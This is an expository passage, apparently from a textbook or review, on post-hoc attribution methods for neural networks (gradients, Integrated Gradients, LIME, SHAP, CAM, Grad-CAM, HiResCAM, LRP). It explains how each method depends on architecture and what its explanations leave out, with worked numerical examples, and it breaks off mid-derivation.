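# Post-hoc explanations of neural networks: how they depend on architecture and what they leave out

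## What a post-hoc explanation reads from a network

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. Neural networks need such explanations because they compute their outputs from millions of learned weights, and inspecting the weights rarely shows why a network labeled a photograph "goldfish". The alternative is a model that people can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They also distinguish model-specific methods, which use gradients, activations or other internals of the network, from model-agnostic methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. What a method uses from the network determines which networks it can explain and much of what its explanations leave out.

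Most post-hoc explanations of neural networks consist of attributions, which are numbers assigned to each input feature (a pixel, a word or a token) for its contribution to one output. For an image, software usually draws the attributions as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.

### One image through a convolutional classifier

Many early methods were designed for one kind of network, the convolutional image classifier. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical example, an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

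The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 small filters over it. Each filter is a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each colour plane. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. This operation, called convolution, produces a grid of numbers for each filter, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative value with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the 96 feature maps to 55 by 55.

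Four more convolutional layers do much the same to the maps they receive. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and edges, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. After the fifth layer there are 256 feature maps, each a coarse grid of 6 by 6 values that still records roughly where in the image something was.

The classification head, the last part of the network, turns features into class scores. Here it strings the 9,216 values into one vector and passes them through fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. It ends with one class score, or logit, for each class. Softmax turns the scores S₁, S₂, … into probabilities:

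Pₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The probability of a class can rise only because the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore used the class score rather than the probability to generate images typical of a class.

An attribution method has to divide one such number among 150,528 input values (224 × 224 × 3). As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, one equation with that many unknowns has infinitely many solutions. Every method therefore needs a further criterion to choose one.

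### Methods that need gradients

Let S(x) be the score that the network gives the class being explained, for an input image x. If S were linear, S(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. In a deep network S is far from linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, with the partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ as its weights. These derivatives are the gradient explanation. Simonyan and colleagues computed them with a single pass of backpropagation, which also computes derivatives during training, and gave each pixel the largest absolute value among its three colour channels.

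The gradient measures the effect of very small changes in the input, so it can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays constant, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0 even though the output there is higher than at x = 0.

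Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The product is still zero wherever the output is flat, because the gradient there is zero.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does. It requires a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

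IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, one sums the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The attributions then have completeness, meaning that they add up to S(x) − S(x′), which is 1 in the flattened example. Some writers also use "completeness" when attributions add up to the output itself. A pixel that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, a black ball on a white background gets none, however much the classifier relies on it.

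SmoothGrad starts from a different complaint, that gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images no person could tell apart, and they proposed averaging them:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂x

Judged by eye, random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 samples changed little. A cleaner map may look more plausible to a person without being more faithful, that is, without better reflecting what the model computes. This concern later led Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) to propose randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which check whether a map changes when the weights or training labels are randomised.

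A linear function shows how these methods differ. Suppose the network computes f = 2x₁ − x₂, with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 5 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The gradient is (2, −1) at every point, so SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, also returns (2, −1). Gradient times input gives (2 × 3, −1 × 1) = (6, −1). Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the difference between them, (3, 1), which also gives (6, −1). These two values sum to 5, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

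If the baseline is (2, 2) instead, where f = 2, Integrated Gradients gives (2, 1), which adds up to 5 − 2. The second feature's attribution changes from negative to positive because its value of 1 is above the old baseline's 0 but below the new baseline's 2. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

### Methods that need only outputs

The other way to find out what a feature does is to take it away and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This is occlusion. With a Pomeranian's face covered, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped steeply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible the network answered "tennis ball". For a single feature the attribution is

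S(x) − S(x with feature i replaced)

where the replacement is often zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, varied the size of the square on one image, and the map settled on the main subject only with the larger squares.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw small random grids of ones and zeros, enlarge them smoothly into masks M₁, …, M_N, multiply the image I by each and record the output f. The importance of a pixel λ is roughly the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

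R(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E(M))) Σₖ f(I ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(λ)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and E(M) is the average mask value.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. For images, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cut the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They grey out random selections of these, record the output f(z) for each altered image z, and fit a linear function g to the list z′ of which superpixels were present. The fit minimises

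Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives more weight to altered images close to the original, and Ω(g) limits the length of the explanation, for instance to at most ten superpixels. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, let v(T) be the output to expect when only the features in a set T are known. The attribution of feature i is its average effect on v over all the orders in which the features could become known:

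φᵢ = Σ over T ⊆ F∖{i} of (|T|! (|F| − |T| − 1)! / |F|!) · (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T))

F is the set of all features. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output, which is completeness with the average output in place of the output at a single baseline. Computing the attributions exactly requires every subset of features, so Lundberg and Lee offer approximations. Kernel SHAP estimates the attributions by weighted regression and uses only the network's outputs. Deep SHAP is faster but passes values backward through the layers.

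SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even on simple functions that meet every formal requirement of both methods. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley rule attributes half the output to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

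The table compares all eight methods on f = 2x₁ − x₂, with zero representing an absent feature. RISE keeps each feature half the time, and LIME may use both features.

| Method | Access needed | Choices besides the class | Result at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivatives at the input | none | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | derivatives at the input | none, but zero acts as a baseline | (6, −1) |
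| Integrated Gradients | derivatives at many points | baseline, number of steps | (6, −1) |
| SmoothGrad | derivatives at many points | noise level, number of samples | (2, −1) |
| Occlusion | outputs | patch size, replacement | (6, −1) |
| RISE | outputs | mask size, share kept, number of masks | (5.5, 2) |
| LIME | outputs | features, replacement, weighting, length | (6, −1) |
| Kernel SHAP | outputs | features, background data | (6, −1) |

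Unlike the other methods, RISE ranks features without giving them signed contributions. When x₂ is present, the output is 5 half the time and −1 the other half, so x₂ scores 2, even though it lowers the output. The score is meaningful only when compared with the average output over all masks, which is 2.5.

### Three kinds of dependence on architecture

People say that an explanation method "depends on the architecture" and may mean any of three things.

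An explanation method may not work on every network. Class activation mapping requires a particular pooling layer just before the classification layer. Its successor, Grad-CAM, drops that requirement but still needs convolutional feature maps, and Guided Backpropagation uses a rule for ReLUs. Even the plain gradient is poorly suited to a random forest, whose output changes in steps and so has zero slope almost everywhere. LIME has none of these restrictions, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it on forests of 1,000 trees.

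A method may also run on a network where its guarantee no longer holds. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers add to their weighted sums), doubling the input doubles the score. Wang and colleagues report a proof that for networks with this scaling property, gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so it also has completeness. With biases, the equality can fail. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient times input gives 0, although the output has changed by 1 from its baseline value. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backward through the layers, was designed to have completeness, but Ancona and colleagues showed that it does not in recurrent networks that multiply the outputs of units together. They also found that one form of layer-wise relevance propagation failed to give meaningful attributions with sigmoid units.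 The software draws a map in all these cases, so the failure is easy to miss.

Finally, a method may give different maps for networks that make identical predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At (3, 1), both output 1. For this input and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT's standard rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other. Each pair adds up to 1, so a completeness check would not detect the difference.

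Methods that avoid this have implementation invariance, meaning that their attributions depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) counts SmoothGrad and SHAP among them, and notes that attributions without this property may carry information about the architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues regard that as a defect, since accidents of training could determine which of two networks with the same function is produced. That seems right for someone who wants to know which inputs drive the predictions. But an invariant method can't show how a particular network arrives at them, because it gives the same answer for every network that computes the same function. Two architectures trained on the same photographs will normally learn somewhat different functions, so their maps can differ even under an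 invariant method.

### Partiality

An explanation is partial when it reports some of the quantities that determine an output and omits others. A partial explanation can still be correct. For f = 2x₁ − x₂, the gradient (2, −1) gives the slopes exactly but omits the input values, which are also needed to compute the output.

Explanations of real networks can omit a lot. Around any one input, a ReLU network behaves as a linear function w·x + b. A gradient map shows w but omits b, the combined effect of the biases. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, in which the bias part alone classified more than 30 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. Integrated Gradients accounts for the whole change in the score, but gives only one number per feature. Its inventors say it does not address interactions between features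 or the logic the network uses.

Model-agnostic methods avoid the first kind of dependence because they run on any model that returns an output, but their explanations are also partial. Someone must still choose the features, and a poor choice can leave the model's behaviour unexplained. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain. Someone must also choose how to remove a feature. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a model may classify an oval region pasted on a blank canvas as "balloon", and Innani and colleagues note that blanked-out patches in pathology images don't look like tissue and distort the attributions. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods entirely by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they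 summarise each feature's influence.

These choices affect the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For SHAP, they single out the assumption about what it means for a feature to be "absent". One can replace absent features with values from reference data, either ignoring the features still present or using only values that fit them. The two approaches generally agree only when the features are statistically independent.

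All of these methods, whatever access they have to the network, also need a single number to explain. A classifier already outputs such a number for each class. When a network instead returns an embedding, a vector meant for comparison with other vectors, the user has to construct the number first.

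## Class activation maps and the layers they need

Class activation mapping (CAM) divides a class score among the cells of the last convolutional feature maps instead of among pixels. These cells are few and close to the output, and each still corresponds roughly to a region of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived the method for networks with a particular arrangement of final layers, and most later variants are designed to work without it.

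### Why CAM needs its ending

In the networks that CAM explains, global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer and replaces each feature map with the average of its values. A single linear layer then computes the class scores from these averages. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in each map, and wₖ the weight that connects map k to the class being explained. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. The class score is then

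S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same score is also

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The average of the class activation map M over its Z cells is exactly the class score, so M has completeness apart from the factor 1/Z. M is also class-specific, because each class has its own weights and the same image therefore gives different maps for different classes. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

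Swapping the sums gives one map per class only because wₖ is the same in every cell. If the last layer has a separate weight for each cell, there is no single wₖ to multiply the feature map by. If several layers with ReLUs follow the convolutions, the score is not a sum over cells, because the effect of one cell depends on the values in the others. With global max pooling, only the highest cell of each feature map affects the score. When Zhou and colleagues used it in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the network classified about as well as with average pooling, but its maps located objects less accurately.

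Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers. To explain them, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear layer, then retrained the network. They reported that this usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent. AlexNet's error rate rose more, from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9. The maps explain the rebuilt networks, which may not use the same evidence as the originals.

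### Grad-CAM replaces the weights with average gradients

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) makes the rebuilding unnecessary. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of a chosen convolutional layer and average the derivatives over each feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

They use these averages where CAM uses the weights of the linear layer, and set negative results to zero:

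L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

In a network that ends the way CAM requires, the derivative ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ/Z in every cell, so its average is also wₖ/Z. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is therefore CAM divided by Z. Software rescales the map before drawing it, which removes the factor of 1/Z. Many networks end this way, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, as Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

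In networks with other final layers, the derivative usually varies from cell to cell, and the average discards that variation. For example, suppose a network has one feature map with four cells, which feed a linear layer with a separate weight for each cell and no bias.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Weight | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
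| Weight × value | −4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average weight × value (Grad-CAM) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The class score is 1. The weights average 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged. Its brightest cell is the top left, which lowered the score by 4. The top right cell raised the score more than any other but appears only a quarter as bright as the top left. If all four weights had been 1, the score would have been 7 and the last two rows of the table would match.

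Grad-CAM approximates the gradient by one flat spatial pattern, scaled by one number for each feature map. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) prove in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that this is the best approximation with a single scaled pattern only if the dominant pattern in the gradient is also flat. The dominant pattern is usually uneven when the object is small.

### HiResCAM and its guarantee

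HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping), which Draelos and Carin proposed, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

In the example this gives the third row of the table, −4, 3, 0 and 2, which adds up to the score of 1.

The proof that this works in general is short. Suppose that exactly one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The score is then

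S = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) + b

and the derivative with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is the weight wₖ(i, j). H(i, j) is therefore the exact amount that cell (i, j) adds to the score, and the whole map adds up to S − b. A cell is positive only if it raised the score.

The guarantee holds only for the last convolutional layer, and only if a single linear layer follows it. If more fully connected layers follow, the derivatives depend on which ReLUs are active. The map may still add up to the score in a network without biases, for the same reason that gradient times input can. But a cell's value no longer shows how much the score would change without that cell.

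Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM maps differ from the cells' true contributions when the condition holds. They altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, and computed maps for the validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with 20 kinds of object. The mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet, which shows that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differ in trained networks. HiResCAM's distance was 0 throughout, as the proof guarantees.

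People often prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as the more focused in 80 per cent of answers and HiResCAM's in 13 per cent. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. This overlap is useful for finding objects, but a classifier may recognise a train partly by its tracks, and a faithful map would then have to include them.

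### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the maps on a network that cannot use part of its input, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They took a VGG-style classifier, whose last feature maps have 14 rows, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the first fully connected layer. The upper five rows still receive information from some way down the image, so only the bottom 24 per cent of the pixels lost all influence on the output. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the correct class among its top five answers for 87.0 per cent of images, compared with 90.4 per cent without the change.

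They then made images with two animals of the same class, one above the other, so that the lower animal lay in the unseen strip. To measure how much of a map fell in the strip, they divided the map's Euclidean norm there by its norm over the whole image. The result was 22.7 per cent for Grad-CAM on one of their two image sets, and 0 for HiResCAM. A uniform map would score about 49 per cent, so Grad-CAM did favour the part that the network could use. But the correct score was zero, and someone who saw the lower animal highlighted would wrongly conclude that it had helped the network classify the image.

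A theorem in the same paper explains the result. In a randomly initialised network with one convolutional and one linear layer, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive even in the half of the image that the network cannot use, wherever that half is not black. The theorem requires more than 20 filters and covers only untrained networks, which is why the experiment on a trained network matters.

HiResCAM had a different fault in this test. Its map was zero in all nine disconnected rows, which covered 61 per cent of the image after enlargement. More than a third of the image therefore looked irrelevant although it could still affect the score. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells of the last feature maps, and a cell can depend on pixels well outside the square that represents it in the enlarged map.

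### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ addresses a different complaint. In a photograph of several dogs, different feature maps may respond to different dogs, and those with only a few active cells get a small average gradient. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, give a hypothetical case with three feature maps of 80 cells, of which 15, 4 and 2 are active. If the gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest region almost disappears. They replace the plain average with

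wₖ = Σᵢⱼ cₖ(i, j) · ReLU(∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

where Y is the exponential of the class score and the coefficients cₖ(i, j) come from its second and third derivatives.

The coefficients in Grad-CAM++ have little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature maps. Excluding outliers, the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53 for one image in VGG16, and they clustered around 0.5 across 10,000 images. Grad-CAM++ is therefore practically the same as Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging.

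To compare the methods, Lerma and Lucas dimmed each image according to its map and ran the network again. Over 4,219 images, the output with Grad-CAM++ was on average 1.24 times the output with Grad-CAM, but only 1.06 times the output with the simpler version.

In a network with the final layers that CAM requires, the gradient has the same sign as wₖ throughout a feature map. Because Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients, it ignores every feature map with a negative weight, and so differs from CAM even on these networks, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM match CAM. It also keeps a single weight per feature map, and it did worse than Grad-CAM in the test with the unseen strip, at 28.8 per cent.

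### What the maps leave out

All these methods start from the values in the chosen layer and ignore how the network computed them. A bright cell shows that something in its region raised the score, but not whether that was an ear, a texture or the background. The enlarged heat map appears to score individual pixels, but the methods only calculate scores for the cells of the chosen layer.

The final ReLU removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because, without it, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. In the four-cell example, though, applying a ReLU to HiResCAM gives 0, 3, 0 and 2. These values add up to 5 instead of 1, and the cell with the largest effect becomes 0.

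Selvaraju and colleagues also suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to draw a second map that shows evidence against a class. With HiResCAM, this second map recovers the missing 4 in the top left. With Grad-CAM, the average weight is −1 and the second map is zero everywhere after the ReLU, so the negative evidence appears in neither map.

Rescaling also hides how strongly the network supports a class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" a probability near zero. Grad-CAM for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is fair for locating the dog, but the map doesn't show that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability.

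Class activation maps also leave out fine detail. The final feature maps often have only 7 by 7 cells, so in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the image interpolates smoothly between the cells but adds no information.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured the effect on brain scans, using a classifier that had 97.9 per cent accuracy and a final grid of 8 by 8 cells. Pituitary tumours covered an average of 1.41 per cent of the image, or 0.90 of a cell. In scans with these tumours, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the tumour 1.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a random point would. HiResCAM's did so 5.7 per cent of the time. A miss does not prove that a map is unfaithful, because a classifier may use tissue around a tumour, but a grid this coarse could hardly have shown a tumour of that size.

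### Earlier layers

Earlier layers have finer grids, but maps computed from them can be less accurate. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, and the closer the layer was to the input, the less well the map located the cat. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between neighbouring layers with the same grid size but sharply where the grid size changed. In the earlier groups of layers, it no longer picked out the right animal.

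Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, which occur all over an image. An edge may support "cat" in one place and count against it in another, and a single average weight cannot represent both. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they combined maps from an 8 by 8 and a 30 by 30 layer for all 859 tumour scans in their test set. When weights varied from cell to cell, adding the finer layer raised the share of scans in which the map's highest point fell inside the tumour from 25.8 to 43.3 per cent. With one weight per feature map, adding that layer lowered the share from 20.5 to 18.7 per cent.

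In a ResNet, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are guaranteed to coincide only at the last convolutional layer, which has the coarsest grid. At earlier layers they can differ, and HiResCAM's proof no longer applies. At the input image, HiResCAM becomes gradient times input, with the noise typical of pixel-level gradients.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch by a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through layers that mix information among them. It has no convolutional feature maps. The standard version adds a classification token that doesn't correspond to any patch, and only this token reaches the classification head.

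Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer requires choosing a substitute for the feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidates within each layer, including the tokens at several stages and the attention weights that control how tokens mix. The user must also choose the layer, and whether to average the gradients over the patch tokens or take those of the classification token. Attention runs in several parallel "heads", which the user can combine before or after the ReLU. The user then discards the classification token and arranges the remaining values in a grid, assuming that each token still describes its original patch after the mixing.

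These choices yield well over 100 plausible maps for a single standard model, ViT-B/16. Wall and colleagues drew many of them for one photograph of a terrier. Some marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Averaging over patch tokens in the final layer could leave the map nearly blank, because the head receives only the classification token and the patch tokens there may have no gradient. Maps from middle layers often looked more convincing, but choosing a layer for that reason selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

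Published work seldom reports these choices. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, and 101 of them cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. Without such details, readers cannot tell whether two heat maps differ because of the models or only because of the procedures used to produce them.

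### The case for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it works for any output that is differentiable with respect to the feature maps, so Selvaraju and colleagues could also apply it to image captions and to answers to questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, it highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow". Grad-CAM also requires no retraining, so VGG-16 kept its classification error of 30.4 per cent, while the version rebuilt for CAM had an error of 33.4 per cent.

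The maps can also reveal faults in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained one to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training images showed mostly male doctors and female nurses. After they balanced the images by gender, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

The evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful to the model is more modest. Its rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254, higher than CAM's 0.208 but still weak. Grad-CAM also passes the randomisation tests of Adebayo et al., as both Draelos and Carin and Taimeskhanov et al. acknowledge.

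The objection to averaging gradients does not apply at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet or another network with CAM's ending, because each channel's gradient is the same at every position there. Where a single linear layer follows without pooling, HiResCAM gives a better explanation than Grad-CAM and also needs only one backward pass. Neither method is guaranteed to be faithful for networks with deeper endings. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) concludes that no single weighting rule yet combines guaranteed faithfulness with high resolution, low computation and use on any model.

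## Backward rules written for particular layers

A method can show finer detail than a class activation map by passing a signal back through every layer to the pixels. The plain gradient does this with the chain rule, but its maps are usually noisy. Several other methods use the same backward pass but replace the derivative at certain layers with their own rules. Their maps often look cleaner, but each rule suits only some kinds of layer, and several of the rules give almost the same map whichever class is being explained.

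### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet (deconvolutional network) to see which image patterns activated their network's filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches the gradient computation at convolutional and max pooling layers and differs only at the ReLUs.

The gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. DeconvNet passes the signal back only if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the forward input. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and others introduced in 2014, applies both conditions. The table shows the three rules for a layer of four units.

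| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU (forward) | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from the layer above (backward) | 5 | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| Gradient | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient keeps the signal from unit 3, which was active and counted against the class. Unit 2 was inactive, so a small change in its input would not have affected the score, but DeconvNet passes its signal on.

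A backward rule that discards negative signals can entirely miss an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). When x₁ is above 1, the output falls as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1. But the signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) in the backward pass is never positive, so DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation attribute nothing to x₂, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂.

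Guided Grad-CAM multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to combine a class-specific region with fine detail. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the product still has the problems Guided Backpropagation causes by discarding negative signals. The fine detail comes entirely from Guided Backpropagation, so it is only as class-specific as that method.

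### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the pixels. These shares are called relevance. Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be the amount that unit i adds to the weighted sum zⱼ of unit j, and let Rⱼ be the relevance of unit j. The epsilon rule gives each unit a share in proportion to what it added:

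Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. The alpha-beta rule treats positive contributions (z⁺) and negative ones (z⁻) separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

where α − β = 1 and β is at least 0. With α = 1 and β = 0 it becomes the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. A further variant, the gamma rule, gives positive contributions extra weight but keeps the negative ones.

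For f = 2x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1), the two inputs contribute 6 and −1, and the score is 5.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (ε close to 0) | 6 | −1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 10 | −5 |
| Z-plus | 5 | 0 |

All three rows add up to 5, so completeness can't be used to choose between the rules. Only the epsilon rule gives the amounts that the inputs added.

People have mostly chosen between the rules by trying them out. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial by LRP's developers, α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while the z-plus rule was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the epsilon rule works well for language, and that the alpha-beta and gamma rules suit convolutional layers better.

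*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared the rules on networks that classify graphs, using artificial data for which the correct nodes were known. When the signal formed a structured pattern, the epsilon and gamma rules placed about 93 to 98 per cent of the relevance on the correct nodes and did better than the alpha-beta and z-plus rules. When the signal was very sparse, every rule did badly, and the highest-ranked node was correct only 27 to 33 per cent of the time. Because the networks classified graphs rather than images, this ranking of the rules may not carry over to convolutional networks.

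### When the epsilon rule is just gradient times input

In a network of ReLUs without biases, the epsilon rule gives the same result as gradient times input if ε is small enough to ignore. Ancona and colleagues prove this one layer at a time, starting from the output. Suppose that the relevance of each unit j in some layer equals its activation times the derivative of the score, Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂S/∂aⱼ. This holds at the output, where the relevance is S and the derivative is 1. The epsilon rule then gives the layer below

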